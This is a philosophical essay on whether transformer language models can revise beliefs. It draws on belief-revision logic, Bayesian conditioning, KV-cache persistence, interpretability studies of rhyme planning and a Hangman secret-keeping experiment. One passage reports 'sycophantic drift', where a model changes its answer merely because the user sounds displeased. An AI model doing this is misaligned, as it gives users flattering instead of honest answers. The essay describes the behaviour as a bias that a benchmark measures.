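# Can language models without persistent mental states revise beliefs?

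## What does it mean to revise a belief?

Belief revision is a change in what a subject believes because of new information. Since antiquity, philosophers have discussed how beliefs change, and logicians and computer scientists have treated the topic as its own field since the mid-1980s. Researchers have recently extended the term to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, though critics doubt that it applies to them.

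A user asks a model whether the city museum opens on Mondays, and the model answers that it does. The user then pastes in a notice from the museum's website stating that the museum is closed on Mondays and has been all year. The user asks again, and the model answers that the museum is closed on Mondays.

An experimenter who records these two answers may well report that the model revised a belief. *Belief Revision* (2024), a study of how models adapt their reasoning to new information, likewise equates a model's beliefs with its output. It tests for revision with questions that require the model either to change an earlier conclusion or to keep it. This definition is convenient because experimenters can observe outputs, but it doesn't distinguish answering differently from believing differently, and the critics' whole case rests on that distinction.

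A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its *weights* are the numbers that training sets and that normally stay the same while people use the model. Its *context* is the text it can read when it produces its next token, including the conversation so far. A *forward pass* is one run of the network, which yields a probability for each possible next token. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the software produces longer text by selecting a fairly probable token, adding it to the text and running the network again. In the museum exchange, the weights are the same for both answers, but only the second answer's context contains the notice.

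### More than a changed answer

A language model's answers can change for reasons unrelated to evidence. The software usually picks tokens with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A model may also change its answer when the user merely sounds displeased. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for the consistency of beliefs across conversations, calls this last case sycophantic drift and attributes it to a bias in the model rather than new information, whereas a revision is caused by external evidence.

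Evidence must also change the belief in the right way. In *The Revisability View of Belief*, the philosopher Grace Helton lists three conditions for rational revision. The change must respond to evidence, so someone who loses the judgment that today is Wednesday because they were struck by lightning has not rationally revised it. The change must go in the direction that the evidence supports. And it must come about in a suitable way. Helton imagines someone who believes that there are no extraterrestrials, reads in a reliable newspaper that the government has captured one, falls off a chair in shock and loses the belief because of a blow to the head. The report caused the person to lose the belief and was evidence against it, but this is not rational revision.

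A language model could fail in a similar way. Suppose a model reversed its previous answer whenever someone pasted in a long text, whatever the text was about. The closure notice would then cause the new answer, which would be correct, but a soup recipe would have had the same effect. To rule this out, an experimenter has to vary the notice's content and check whether the answer changes to match.

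### Believing, supposing and saying

Even an answer that follows the content of the notice may not express a belief. Philosophers use "believing" to mean taking something to be the case, which needs no reflection or special conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of believing that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person can entertain the same thought without believing it. If the user had written "suppose the museum were shut on Mondays", a sensible reply would plan around a closed museum without committing anyone to the claim that it is closed. An actor playing a museum guide can announce the opening hours in the script, and someone reading the notice aloud over the phone is only passing on what it says.

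We can distinguish belief from imagination by what counts as a failure. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that falsity alone makes a belief defective, whereas nothing is wrong with falsely imagining oneself as the head chef of a French restaurant. They also distinguish believing from carrying information. A dictionary and animal tracks in snow both carry information, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

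Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world, because those states serve only to match the text, and a useful falsehood can do that perfectly well. They think further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the goal of those same states and so turn them into beliefs. This second claim is open to question because human raters can reward only what looks true to them. Still, the argument shows that two models could give identical answers to a question while only one of them had a belief about it.

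A subject's later reasoning and actions are further evidence of whether it believes what it said. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes beliefs as states that typically respond to evidence, guide action and serve as fixed points in reasoning. If the model states that the museum is closed on Mondays and then schedules the user's visit for Monday at ten, there is reason to doubt that the statement expressed a belief. The doubt would remain even if the statement were sincere. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely affirm the intellectual equality of the races and yet often act and react in ways that seem inconsistent with it. He concludes that a person's judgment in the moment can differ from their lasting belief.

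Philosophers call a belief *occurrent* while it is active in the mind, and *dispositional* when the subject holds it without currently thinking of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but rarely thinks about ties. He holds the dispositional belief throughout, even though the occurrent belief comes and goes. On a common view of memory, the dispositional belief is a stored representation that becomes occurrent when Harry retrieves it.

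Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a language model's dispositional representations are in its weights and its occurrent ones are in its *activations*, the temporary patterns of activity that arise as the network processes a text. If so, the closure notice does not change what the weights contain about the museum, and only the occurrent representation differs between the two answers. This difference is not necessarily a revision. When Harry stops thinking about ties and starts thinking about lunch, one occurrent belief replaces another, but he has not changed his mind about anything.

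### Revision in logic

The dominant formal theory of belief revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a subject's beliefs as a *belief set*, which is a set of sentences together with everything that follows logically from them. No real person believes every consequence of their beliefs, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* follows the philosopher Isaac Levi in reading the set as what the subject is committed to believing.

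Take a belief set built from three sentences:

- A: The museum opens on every weekday.
- B: Monday is a weekday.
- C: The museum opens on Mondays.

Sentence C follows from A and B, which turns out to matter. The theory defines three operations on such a set.

| Operation | What happens | Main sentences afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion by "The museum has a café" | The new sentence goes in and nothing comes out | A, B, C, "The museum has a café" |
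| Contraction by C | C comes out, and so does A, because A and B together would bring C back | B |
| Revision by "not C" | Contraction by C, then expansion by "not C" | B, "not C", and as a consequence "not A" |

The last row applies a rule called the Levi identity. Write K for the belief set, ÷ for contraction, + for expansion and * for revision. To revise by a sentence p, the subject first removes the negation of p and then adds p:

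K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

In the museum case p is "The museum does not open on Mondays", so the sentence to remove first is C.

Logic alone does not determine which other sentence the subject should give up. Giving up B, that Monday is a weekday, and keeping A, that the museum opens every weekday, would have blocked C equally well. The theory therefore also needs a ranking of beliefs by how much the subject would lose in giving them up, which Gärdenfors called *epistemic entrenchment*. The subject gives up A because hardly anything depends on it, while a great deal depends on the calendar.

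The subject's earlier state therefore includes more than a list of believed sentences. The encyclopedia illustrates this with two people who agree on everything relevant but respond differently to the same news. In a museum version of the example, suppose Abe and Bob both believe that the museum and the café next door open on Mondays. Abe learned the two facts separately, while Bob knows about the museum and believes that the café opens exactly when the museum does. After reading the notice, Abe still expects to get coffee on Monday, but Bob does not.

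Basic AGM also requires the subject to accept any new sentence it receives. Many logicians find this too strong and have built variants in which the subject first decides whether the new sentence is credible. These variants matter for interpreting experiments, because a model that keeps its first answer when the new information looks forged may be handling the evidence well.

Logicians often reserve "revision" for new information about an unchanged world and use "update" for information that the world has changed. The notice in the example covers the whole year, so it contradicts the model's first answer, and this is revision in the narrow sense. If the notice had instead announced that the museum would stop opening on Mondays from next week, the first answer might have been true when the model gave it, and there would have been no error to correct.

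### Revision in probability

AGM treats belief as all or nothing. Bayesian theories instead use *credence*, the strength of a belief on a scale from 0 to 1. One traditional interpretation of this number is based on betting. A visitor with a credence of 0.8 that the museum opens on Mondays should be willing to pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does.

The Bayesian rule for revision is *conditioning*, also called conditionalization. In the description given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the subject reduces to zero the credence of every possibility that the new evidence rules out, and then scales up the remaining credences by a common factor until they again sum to 1. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, with Cr for the old credences, this comes to

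new credence in H = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E)

Let H be the claim that the museum opens on Mondays, and E the claim that its website has a notice of Monday closure. The visitor starts with a credence of 0.8 in H. Websites contain mistakes, so the visitor gives E a probability of 0.05 if H is true and 0.9 if H is false. Multiplying these probabilities gives a credence for each of the four combinations of H and E being true or false.

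| Possibility | Before reading the notice | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opens on Mondays, notice of closure | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Opens on Mondays, no such notice | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0 |
| Shut on Mondays, notice of closure | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Shut on Mondays, no such notice | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0 |

Reading the notice rules out the second and fourth rows. The probabilities in the other two sum to 0.22, and dividing each by 0.22 gives the last column. The visitor's credence that the museum opens on Mondays has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.18. It stays above zero because the evidence is only that the notice exists, and the notice could be wrong.

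The visitor could have worked out the figure of 0.18 without visiting the website. It is their *conditional credence*, the credence in H on the supposition that there is such a notice. The handbook chapter *Conditionalization* motivates the rule with the idea that our credences after learning something should reflect our earlier credences on the supposition that it was true. Supposing and revising therefore both give 0.18, but only someone who revises gives up 0.8 and adopts 0.18 as their actual credence.

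This matters for language models because a forward pass outputs a conditional probability, the probability of the next token given the context. A critic can accept that the model gives "yes" a high probability without the notice and a low one with it, but still argue that nothing in the model changed from one value to the other, and that the two answers are two entries in a fixed table.

### The persistence objection

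Both formal accounts require an existing state. AGM revision takes a belief set and an input and returns a new belief set, and conditioning updates an old credence function. Someone who first learns of the museum by reading the notice forms a belief about its hours but does not revise one. The states before and after must also belong to the same subject. If Anna believes that the museum opens on Mondays, and Ben, who has read the notice, believes that it does not, the difference between their beliefs is not a revision.

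It is less clear how much the formal theories require beyond this. AGM does not explicitly represent time. It uses only a function from one belief set to another, which applies whether or not the first set persisted in anyone's mind until the input arrived. A minority view called time-slice Bayesianism goes further, holding that the credences a person ought to have depend only on that person's total evidence at the time, not on earlier credences. The usual descriptions of revision nevertheless assume a continuing believer. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, defines revision as an agent modifying its beliefs when new information contradicts its current knowledge state.

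Critics of the claim that language models revise beliefs build on that assumption. Their reasoning, which may be called the persistence objection, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Revising a belief is a change in the state of one subject over time.
2. The change counts as revision only if it happens because of evidence.
3. Such a change requires a mental state that lasts until the evidence acts on it.
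4. Language models have no mental states that last in this way.
5. Therefore language models do not revise beliefs.

The first three premises are conceptual. They concern what "revision" means and presupposes, so no measurement of a model could refute them. Premise 3 differs from premise 1, since a cinema screen changes over time even though no single picture on it lasts and then changes. An objector has to explain why belief is different from the screen in this respect.

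Premise 4 is at least largely empirical, and it has support in the technical literature. *Position* (2025), a paper against treating language-model agents as ordinary agents, describes the models as stateless, meaning that they store no lasting record of prompts and outputs between interactions and undergo no classical state transition while running. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise finds that most current methods for reasoning in internal states do not keep those states across interactions, and it lists revising beliefs as a requirement separate from retaining information. But the museum exchange takes place within a single conversation, so a lack of memory between conversations would not be enough for the objection. It has to show that nothing suitable lasts from the first answer to the second, even though the text of the first answer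 is still in the context and the software may have stored some of the earlier computation.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider a related objection. If a subject has beliefs only when it can change them in response to evidence, as Helton holds, and if a trained model with frozen weights can no longer learn, then the model has no beliefs. They reply that models learn from material in the prompt, although they do not retain it afterwards. The persistence objection is narrower. Its defenders can accept that the model believes one thing about the museum when it gives the first answer and another when it gives the second, but still deny that the first belief became the second.

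Premise 4 is also partly conceptual, because it concerns *mental* states. Engineers can establish which weights, text or stored results a model keeps between two answers. Whether any of these is a belief depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that for people as well.

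## What persists in a language model, and for how long?

After the model's first answer about the museum, the user pastes in the closure notice and asks again. We can find out what lasts from the first answer to the second by tracing how the model processes the conversation one token at a time.

Almost all current language models are *transformers*, networks made of a stack of similar blocks. A transformer turns each token into a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and passes it through the blocks. Each block adds its output to this vector, which researchers call the *residual stream*. After the last block, the network converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

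Tokens affect one another through *attention*, which takes place in every block. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, a paper on which entity in a language model might have mental states, compare it to a lookup. The network computes a *key*, a *value* and a *query* from each token's vector. The value carries information for use at later tokens, and the key works as an index entry for it. The network compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and adds their values to the current vector in proportion to how well the keys match. In one of their examples, a model completes "Michael Jordan plays" with "basketball". Attention brings information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the network combines the two names and retrieves from its weights that this person plays basketball. Attention then brings that fact to "plays", where the network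 uses it to predict the next word.

The residual stream lasts only as long as the forward pass. Keys and values last longer, because the software saves them in the *key-value cache*. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how services manage these caches, divides answering a prompt into two phases. In the first, called *prefill* or *pre-filling*, the network processes the whole prompt and writes keys and values for every token. In the second, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each forward pass reads the entire cache and adds one entry per layer.

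In the museum conversation, the first answer therefore leaves entries in the cache. The network reads them while it processes the notice, and again, together with the notice's entries, while it produces the second answer. These entries are much larger than the text. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, about 3,800 tokens produce a cache of about 557 megabytes, or nearly 150 kilobytes for each token, whose text takes up only a few bytes.

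Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves that the cache is an internal state in the control engineer's sense. Write X for the cache after n tokens and w for the token that comes next. Then there are two fixed functions, φ and η, such that

new cache = φ(X, w)

scores for the following token = η(X, w)

The network can therefore compute the scores from just the cache and the new token, and they are exactly the scores it would get by processing the whole text again. The proof relies on information in these models flowing only forwards, from earlier tokens to later ones. A new token cannot change the vectors already computed for earlier tokens, so φ only adds entries to the cache.

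The closure notice therefore leaves the stored results of the first answer unchanged. The cache gains new entries for the notice and keeps the old ones, whereas AGM revision removes the old sentence. If anything here amounts to giving up the claim that the museum opens on Mondays, it must be how later forward passes use the old entries.

Hybrid models, such as AI21's Jamba, work differently. They combine attention layers with recurrent layers, which keep a state of fixed size and partly overwrite it at every token. In the recurrent layers, the notice would change the numbers left by the first answer. The software could still recreate the original numbers by running the text through the network again from the beginning.

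The cache is also a better place to look for a lasting state than the vector behind any single prediction. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) uses "belief state" for a vector that contains all the information in the text so far that helps predict the rest. The term is technical and implies nothing about believing. The paper proves that a model can give perfect next-token probabilities even though the vector behind its prediction is not a belief state. Information that matters only later can stay in the cache until a forward pass uses it.

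### How long each store lasts

Services delete caches fairly quickly. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company's prompt cache holds keys and values, not the tokens themselves, and a later request can reuse them only if it begins with exactly the same text. OpenAI keeps an entry for at least 30 minutes by default, or for at least 12 hours at a higher price. The system in Microsoft's *prompt caching* guide usually clears a cache after 5 to 10 minutes without use, though an extended setting can keep it for up to 24 hours. If the museum user goes to lunch before pasting in the notice, the cache from the first answer may be gone.

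The transcript usually remains available after a break in the conversation. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes how each question and answer accumulates in the context as the conversation goes on, although a chat application may drop the oldest text when the context is full.

Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. According to Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation in 2025, developers could usually omit the reasoning from earlier turns, and Anthropic's software could remove it if they sent it. Under the newer system described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, earlier reasoning stays in the context if the developer's code sends it back unaltered. For all developer accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also restricts changes to the surrounding conversation. An experimenter therefore cannot freely replace the notice and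 keep the reasoning that followed it.

Products and agents can add an external memory, which stores notes outside the model and inserts them into later contexts. Some of these systems edit their notes. In Mem0, described in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts facts from conversations and then adds, updates or deletes entries. Such a system could delete "the museum opens on Mondays" and store the opposite, which looks more like an AGM revision than anything in the cache does. But the change is to a written note, which the model has to read again each time.

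| Store | How long it lasts | Does evidence change it in use? | Can software rebuild it from text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until someone retrains or edits the model | Normally not | No |
| Residual stream | One forward pass | The network computes it afresh for each token | Yes |
| Key-value cache | Minutes to a day or so | Yes, by adding entries | Yes, almost exactly, with the same model |
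| Transcript | As long as the user or service keeps it, up to the context limit | Yes, by adding text | It is the text |
| Written reasoning | One turn, or longer if the software sends it back | Yes, by adding text | Not from the visible conversation alone |
| External memory | Across conversations, until someone or some program deletes it | Yes, and the software can replace old notes | Only if the original conversations survive |

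The weights are the only store that training shapes directly. They normally don't change during a conversation, though some experimental methods adjust them during use. Whether a change to the weights can revise a belief is a separate question.

### The case for statelessness

In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett start with the simplest possible agent, a model that receives one prompt at a time and nothing else. No decision carries over from one prompt to the next. They then add the conversation so far to each prompt. The agent's answers become more coherent, but Perrier and Bennett attribute this to whoever selects, summarises and sends the text. If the application left the closure notice out of the next prompt, the model would have no access to it.

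Perrier and Bennett regard external memory as "just another form of context", since it never updates the model itself. They argue that a conventional software agent updates an internal state after each step, whereas a language model may only write a description of a state, which may contradict what it wrote earlier. They therefore treat an agent's mental state as something observers infer from its accumulated output. They also consider the objection that weights preserve information much as memory does. They accept that weights retain information, but reply that researchers struggle to locate it there and that it can be unreliable. That reply concerns how good the memory is rather than whether it exists, since people have memory even though it is unreliable too.

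*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) treats the model's state mathematically as a window over the most recent tokens. At each step, the oldest token drops out and the new token joins the end. The paper argues that this window is not a mental state, because it is "just a copy of the data", which could exist even if no model ever processed it.

Just after the passage that critics quote, Liu and colleagues say that the activations can legitimately be called a mental state. Activations depend on the model as well as the text, so two models that read the same notice will be in different states. Liu and colleagues also prove that, if the whole text is visible, only one sequence of internal states fits it. This result does not hold when the provider adds hidden instructions, because different instructions could lead to the same visible words.

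The dispute is thus partly over what to call the state. Pakniyat describes the same model once with the text as its state and once with the cache. Both descriptions are correct because either the text or the cache, together with the weights, fixes the probabilities of what comes next. But the proof contradicts the claim in *Position* that a language model in use undergoes no state transition in the classical sense, because a model with a cache undergoes one at every token.

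### A rhyme that arrives early

Beckmann and Butlin use the cache to answer the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argued in 2025 that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. They call the links through attention *attention streams* and count them for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. At token 101, the model can draw on 100 earlier positions in each of its 80 layers, and for each position every layer stores 8 separate pairs of a key and a value:

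8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 attention streams

Each stream carries a signal of 128 numbers. The total of 64,000 signals reflects how much the model computes from the earlier text, but doesn't show that the cache adds information to that text, since anyone with the 100 tokens and the weights could recompute every signal. A better test is whether the cache can hold something the model has worked out but not yet written, and whether this guides what it writes next.

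Beckmann and Butlin's main example is a rhyme. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Researchers searched the model for *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. A "rabbit" feature was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a different rhyme and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the matching word 70% of the time.

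These interventions had an effect at the line break but not at later positions. This suggests that later forward passes read the plan from the entries stored at the line break, so the model did not have to form it again at every word. In an ordinary sense, then, stored information lasted from one forward pass to the next and affected the output.

It is less clear how common such plans are. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for them in open Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. To count as planning, an internal representation had to cause the model to write a particular word later and also shape the preceding words to lead up to it. In the rhyming test, they intervened at the end of the first line, weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the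 time, a fairly high rate given that the best of them rhymed only about 60% of the time without interference. But the altered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did.

Hanna and Ameisen also traced how the Qwen models rhyme. The model writes most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark the upcoming line break direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model retrieves the rhyme sound. The stored information is much less detailed than a plan for a sentence about a rabbit, but it stays in the cache for most of a line before the model uses it.

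Results differ in other models. *What's the plan?* (2026) finds that a feature for words rhyming with "night" is also active at the line break in Google's Gemma2 9B, and researchers can use it there to change the coming rhyme. The matching feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the line break, and intervening there does not change the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses *probes*, simple detectors trained to read information from a model's activations, and finds that information about the rhyme appears at the line break as Qwen, Gemma and Llama models get larger. The interventions are stronger evidence, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

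Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that a planned rhyme is more like an intention than a belief. They think features like the one for playing basketball, which attention also carries forward, are closer to beliefs. The rhyme experiments show that a cache can carry content that the model hasn't written but that later guides its output, and a lasting belief would need at least that. None of these experiments tracked an answer such as "the museum opens on Mondays" as the model received contrary evidence.

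### Rebuilding the cache

When a cache expires, or when the next message goes to another server, the software can run the transcript through the network again. Beckmann and Butlin point out that, with the same model, this pre-filling repeats essentially the same forward passes. The main difference is that the software reads the earlier answer's tokens from the transcript instead of picking them. Rounding in the arithmetic causes slight variations, which they think are too small to change the content of something like the rabbit plan.

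They describe rebuilding caches as the standard practice because storing and moving them takes a lot of resources. But *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) describes systems that instead keep caches in shared storage, where another server can load them even after the original server has shut down.

If the service switches to a different model halfway through, the new model can't use the old cache, because keys and values work only with the weights that produced them. It builds its own cache from the same words. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a switch just after "His hunger". The second model never receives the first model's plan to end the line with "rabbit", and it might finish with "grew into a lifelong habit". Whether the same subject could survive such a switch, or even a move between servers, depends on what the subject is.

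Pre-filling gives the objector a stronger argument than the transcript alone does. A service could discard the cache after every token and recompute it. Pakniyat's proof shows that the probabilities would be the same, so the user would notice only slower answers. Only the text and the weights would last between forward passes, yet after reading the notice the model would still answer that the museum was closed. Pre-filling would also produce the same cache entries if an experimenter had typed the first answer on the model's behalf.

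A state can persist even if software could also rebuild it. Chess players can restore a knocked-over board from the list of moves, but the position still stays on the board between moves. In normal service, the cache likewise persists between the two museum answers. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses an earlier conclusion stored in the cache to produce the second answer or recomputes everything from the words.

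### A secret that is not in the text

If the text and the weights determine everything in the cache, a model should have difficulty keeping a secret it has never written down. Baldelli and colleagues tested this with Hangman, where the model had to choose a word without revealing it and then answer guesses about its letters.

After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word. They tested five words that fitted all the clues, one of which was the revealed word. A model passed if it answered yes to the revealed word and no to the other four, and had not leaked its word earlier.

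Four open models passed in 2% to 12% of games when they kept only the public conversation. With one of four external memory systems added, including Mem0, they passed in 0% to 14%. When the researchers let the models keep their hidden reasoning from earlier turns, they passed in 82% to 98%. They did about as well with a short private note that the model rewrote each turn, passing in 76% to 100%. Without either record, the smallest model often denied every candidate, and a larger one often confirmed several.

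Keeping earlier reasoning in the context did not always make the model consistent. In a second task, models played a patient with an undisclosed illness, and one was consistent only 16% of the time even with that reasoning available.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model restricted to the public conversation can do the task. Suppose two words fit the clues so far, and the next guess requires a different reply for each. The model receives the same text in both cases, so it gives each reply with the same probability in both, and it cannot be right for both words. But the proof assumes that the secret could have been either word given the same text. A model that always derived "piano" from the opening message would stay consistent without storing anything.

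That gap in the proof explains how a model can plan to use the word "rabbit" but mostly fails to keep a secret word in Hangman. The couplet's first line and the weights lead to "rabbit", so the network recomputes the plan whenever it processes the line again. It cannot recover a free choice among thousands of words this way. In ordinary use, chance enters only when the software picks a token, which then becomes part of the text, so a transformer cannot make a random choice and remember it without writing it somewhere.

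### Which claims of statelessness are true

An ordinary model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. If the user starts a new chat tomorrow, with no memory feature and no notice, the weights are the same as before and the model is likely to answer again that the museum opens on Mondays. External memory changes this only by putting text back into the context.

Within a conversation, the claim is false for services as they normally run. The results the network computed during the first answer are usually still in the cache when the notice arrives, and the network reads them while producing the second answer.

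Within a conversation, it is still true that a transformer has no lasting state beyond what the text and the weights determine, apart from tiny rounding differences. Premise 4 of the persistence objection depends on this weaker claim. The claim supports the premise only if a state that software can delete and rebuild without affecting the answers does not count as a lasting mental state. Facts about the hardware and software do not settle whether it counts.

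## Does a belief have to last, or only be open to change?

Between the model's first answer about the museum and the closure notice, only the text, the weights and usually a cache remain, and software could delete and rebuild the cache. Whether any of this amounts to a lasting belief depends on what a belief is. According to *representationalism*, a belief is an internal representation that plays the right part in reasoning and action. According to *dispositionalism*, to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and reason as if it were true. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Philosophers developed all three theories with people and animals in mind, so applying them to a language model extends them to a new kind of case.

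### Beliefs as stored representations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the core of representationalism. Suppose Harry finds plaid ties hideous but rarely thinks about ties. On this theory, he has a stored representation that he retrieves when the subject comes up. The representation must also be ready for use in making inferences and working out how to get what he wants.

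This account defines a belief by its role and sets no minimum duration. A cyclist who sees a car door opening and swerves believes that the door is opening, even if she has forgotten it a minute later. But a representation that disappears before anything can use it is not a belief.

In Fred Dretske's version of the theory, a state represents a condition if it belongs to a subsystem whose function is to enter that state only when the condition holds. For example, some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down, away from water rich in oxygen, which is toxic to them. Dretske did not think bacteria have beliefs. He thought beliefs require many such subsystems that work together, are acquired partly through learning and are ready to guide behaviour. On this account, a subsystem has to last long enough to have a function, but any one of its states can be brief.

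In the museum conversation, the best candidate for a stored belief is a representation in the cache that the museum opens on Mondays. Later forward passes can read and use it. If the cache expires while the user is at lunch, the representation is gone until pre-filling creates a new one. A strict representationalist could say that the belief lapsed and came back. A less strict one could say that the text and the weights together stored it in another form, as a compressed file stores a photograph. The theory does not settle which is right. If the user pastes in the notice straight away, though, the cache entries last from the first answer until the notice, so the question does not arise.

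Showing that the cache contains beliefs is harder. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe four conditions that the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief-like representation in a model. It should track the truth, be consistent with other such representations, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide the model's output. None of these conditions concerns how long the representation lasts. But Herrmann and Levinstein argue that current measurements do not meet this standard. When they tested probes that researchers had trained to recognise true statements, the probes did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, which suggests that the probes had learned something other than truth. Goldstein and Levinstein still expect representationalism to be easier to apply to models than interpretationism,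 because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

The form of the representations would affect how revision works. Some philosophers think beliefs are stored like sentences, and others think they are stored like maps. Moving a mountain on a map also changes its distance from everything else, whereas changing one sentence leaves the others as they were until someone works out the consequences. If a model's representations were map-like, the notice would change its plans for Monday along with its answer about opening hours. If they were sentence-like, the model might change its answer but still recommend lunch in the museum's café that day.

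### A patient who forgets the notice

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Molaison kept many older memories and could follow a conversation, but he formed almost no lasting new memories of facts or events. The neuropsychologist Brenda Milner reported that he once held the number 584 in mind for about fifteen minutes by constantly working through a scheme of sums. A minute or so after he stopped, he could remember neither the number nor the scheme.

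A patient with similar amnesia might have known for decades that the museum opens on Mondays. He reads the closure notice, says that the museum is closed on Mondays and suggests going on Tuesday. Half an hour later, after a phone call, he has forgotten the notice and says that the museum opens on Mondays. It would be odd to deny that he changed his mind while he remembered the notice, so a revision does not have to be permanent. A representationalist might add that his old memory survived and only temporarily stopped determining what he said. The same description fits a language model that returns to its original answer in a new chat, since its weights never changed.

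This example concerns what happens after the evidence arrives. The persistence objection also requires a prior state that lasts until the evidence acts on it, and the patient's old memory easily meets that requirement. Suppose instead that he first hears about the museum at ten o'clock, when a friend tells him it opens on Mondays, and that he reads the notice two minutes later. He still seems to revise a belief, although it lasted only two minutes and he would soon have forgotten it anyway. The objector can still require a lasting state, but it would only have to last a couple of minutes, and a key-value cache normally lasts longer than that.

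### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a belief can be stored outside the head. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, reads that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there. He also endorsed the entry when he wrote it, although Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief requires this.

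A natural objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns the address itself by looking. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a needless step, because nobody explains Inga's trip by saying that she believed the address was in her memory and then looked it up there. Many philosophers remain unconvinced, partly because Otto has to perceive his notebook, while Inga does not perceive her memory.

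A transcript resembles Otto's notebook in that the software makes it available whenever the model produces a token, and the model wrote the first answer itself. But the transcript also contains the user's claims, jokes and suppositions, and a competent model does not endorse all of them. The model also cannot cross anything out. This second difference matters less than it may seem, because Otto could leave an old entry in place, write "moved in March" beneath it and follow the later note.

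If Clark and Chalmers are right, a record that a subject must reread each time can still hold a lasting belief. A transcript would then not be ruled out for being just a copy of the data, because the same is true of the ink in Otto's notebook. But the notebook counts only because Otto uses it, so the comparison assumes that the transcript also belongs to a subject. If Clark and Chalmers are wrong, the case for a lasting belief has to rest on the cache.

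### Beliefs as dispositions

Dispositionalists think a believer's internal states matter only because of what they lead the believer to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. His behaviour is perfectly normal, so it seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is in his head. Someone who believes a claim is typically disposed to agree with it, to show surprise if it turns out false, to accept what follows from it and to rely on it when making plans.

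One standard objection to dispositionalism is that the same belief leads to different behaviour in people with different desires. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Another is that a belief may not show in behaviour at all, as with a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. Dispositionalists can answer that dispositions generally hold only when other things are equal.

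A disposition can be brief, and it can exist while nothing is happening. A glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf. After the first answer, the model would schedule a Monday visit if the user asked for a plan. This remains true during lunch, when no forward pass is running and the cache may have expired. After the notice, the model would choose another day. According to dispositionalism, the model therefore has a state that lasts from the first answer until the notice, even if the cache is deleted in between.

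An objector can say that the model's dispositions never changed, since even before the conversation it was disposed to answer "open" without the notice and "closed" with it. But a person, too, was disposed all along to change their mind on reading such a notice. Being disposed to change one's plans after reading a notice differs from already having the new plans, just as an iron nail can become magnetic if someone strokes it with a magnet, but attracts pins only afterwards. However, the nail changes inside, while in the model's case only the context and cache change. This answer to the objection therefore works only if the disposition belongs to something that includes the context and cache.

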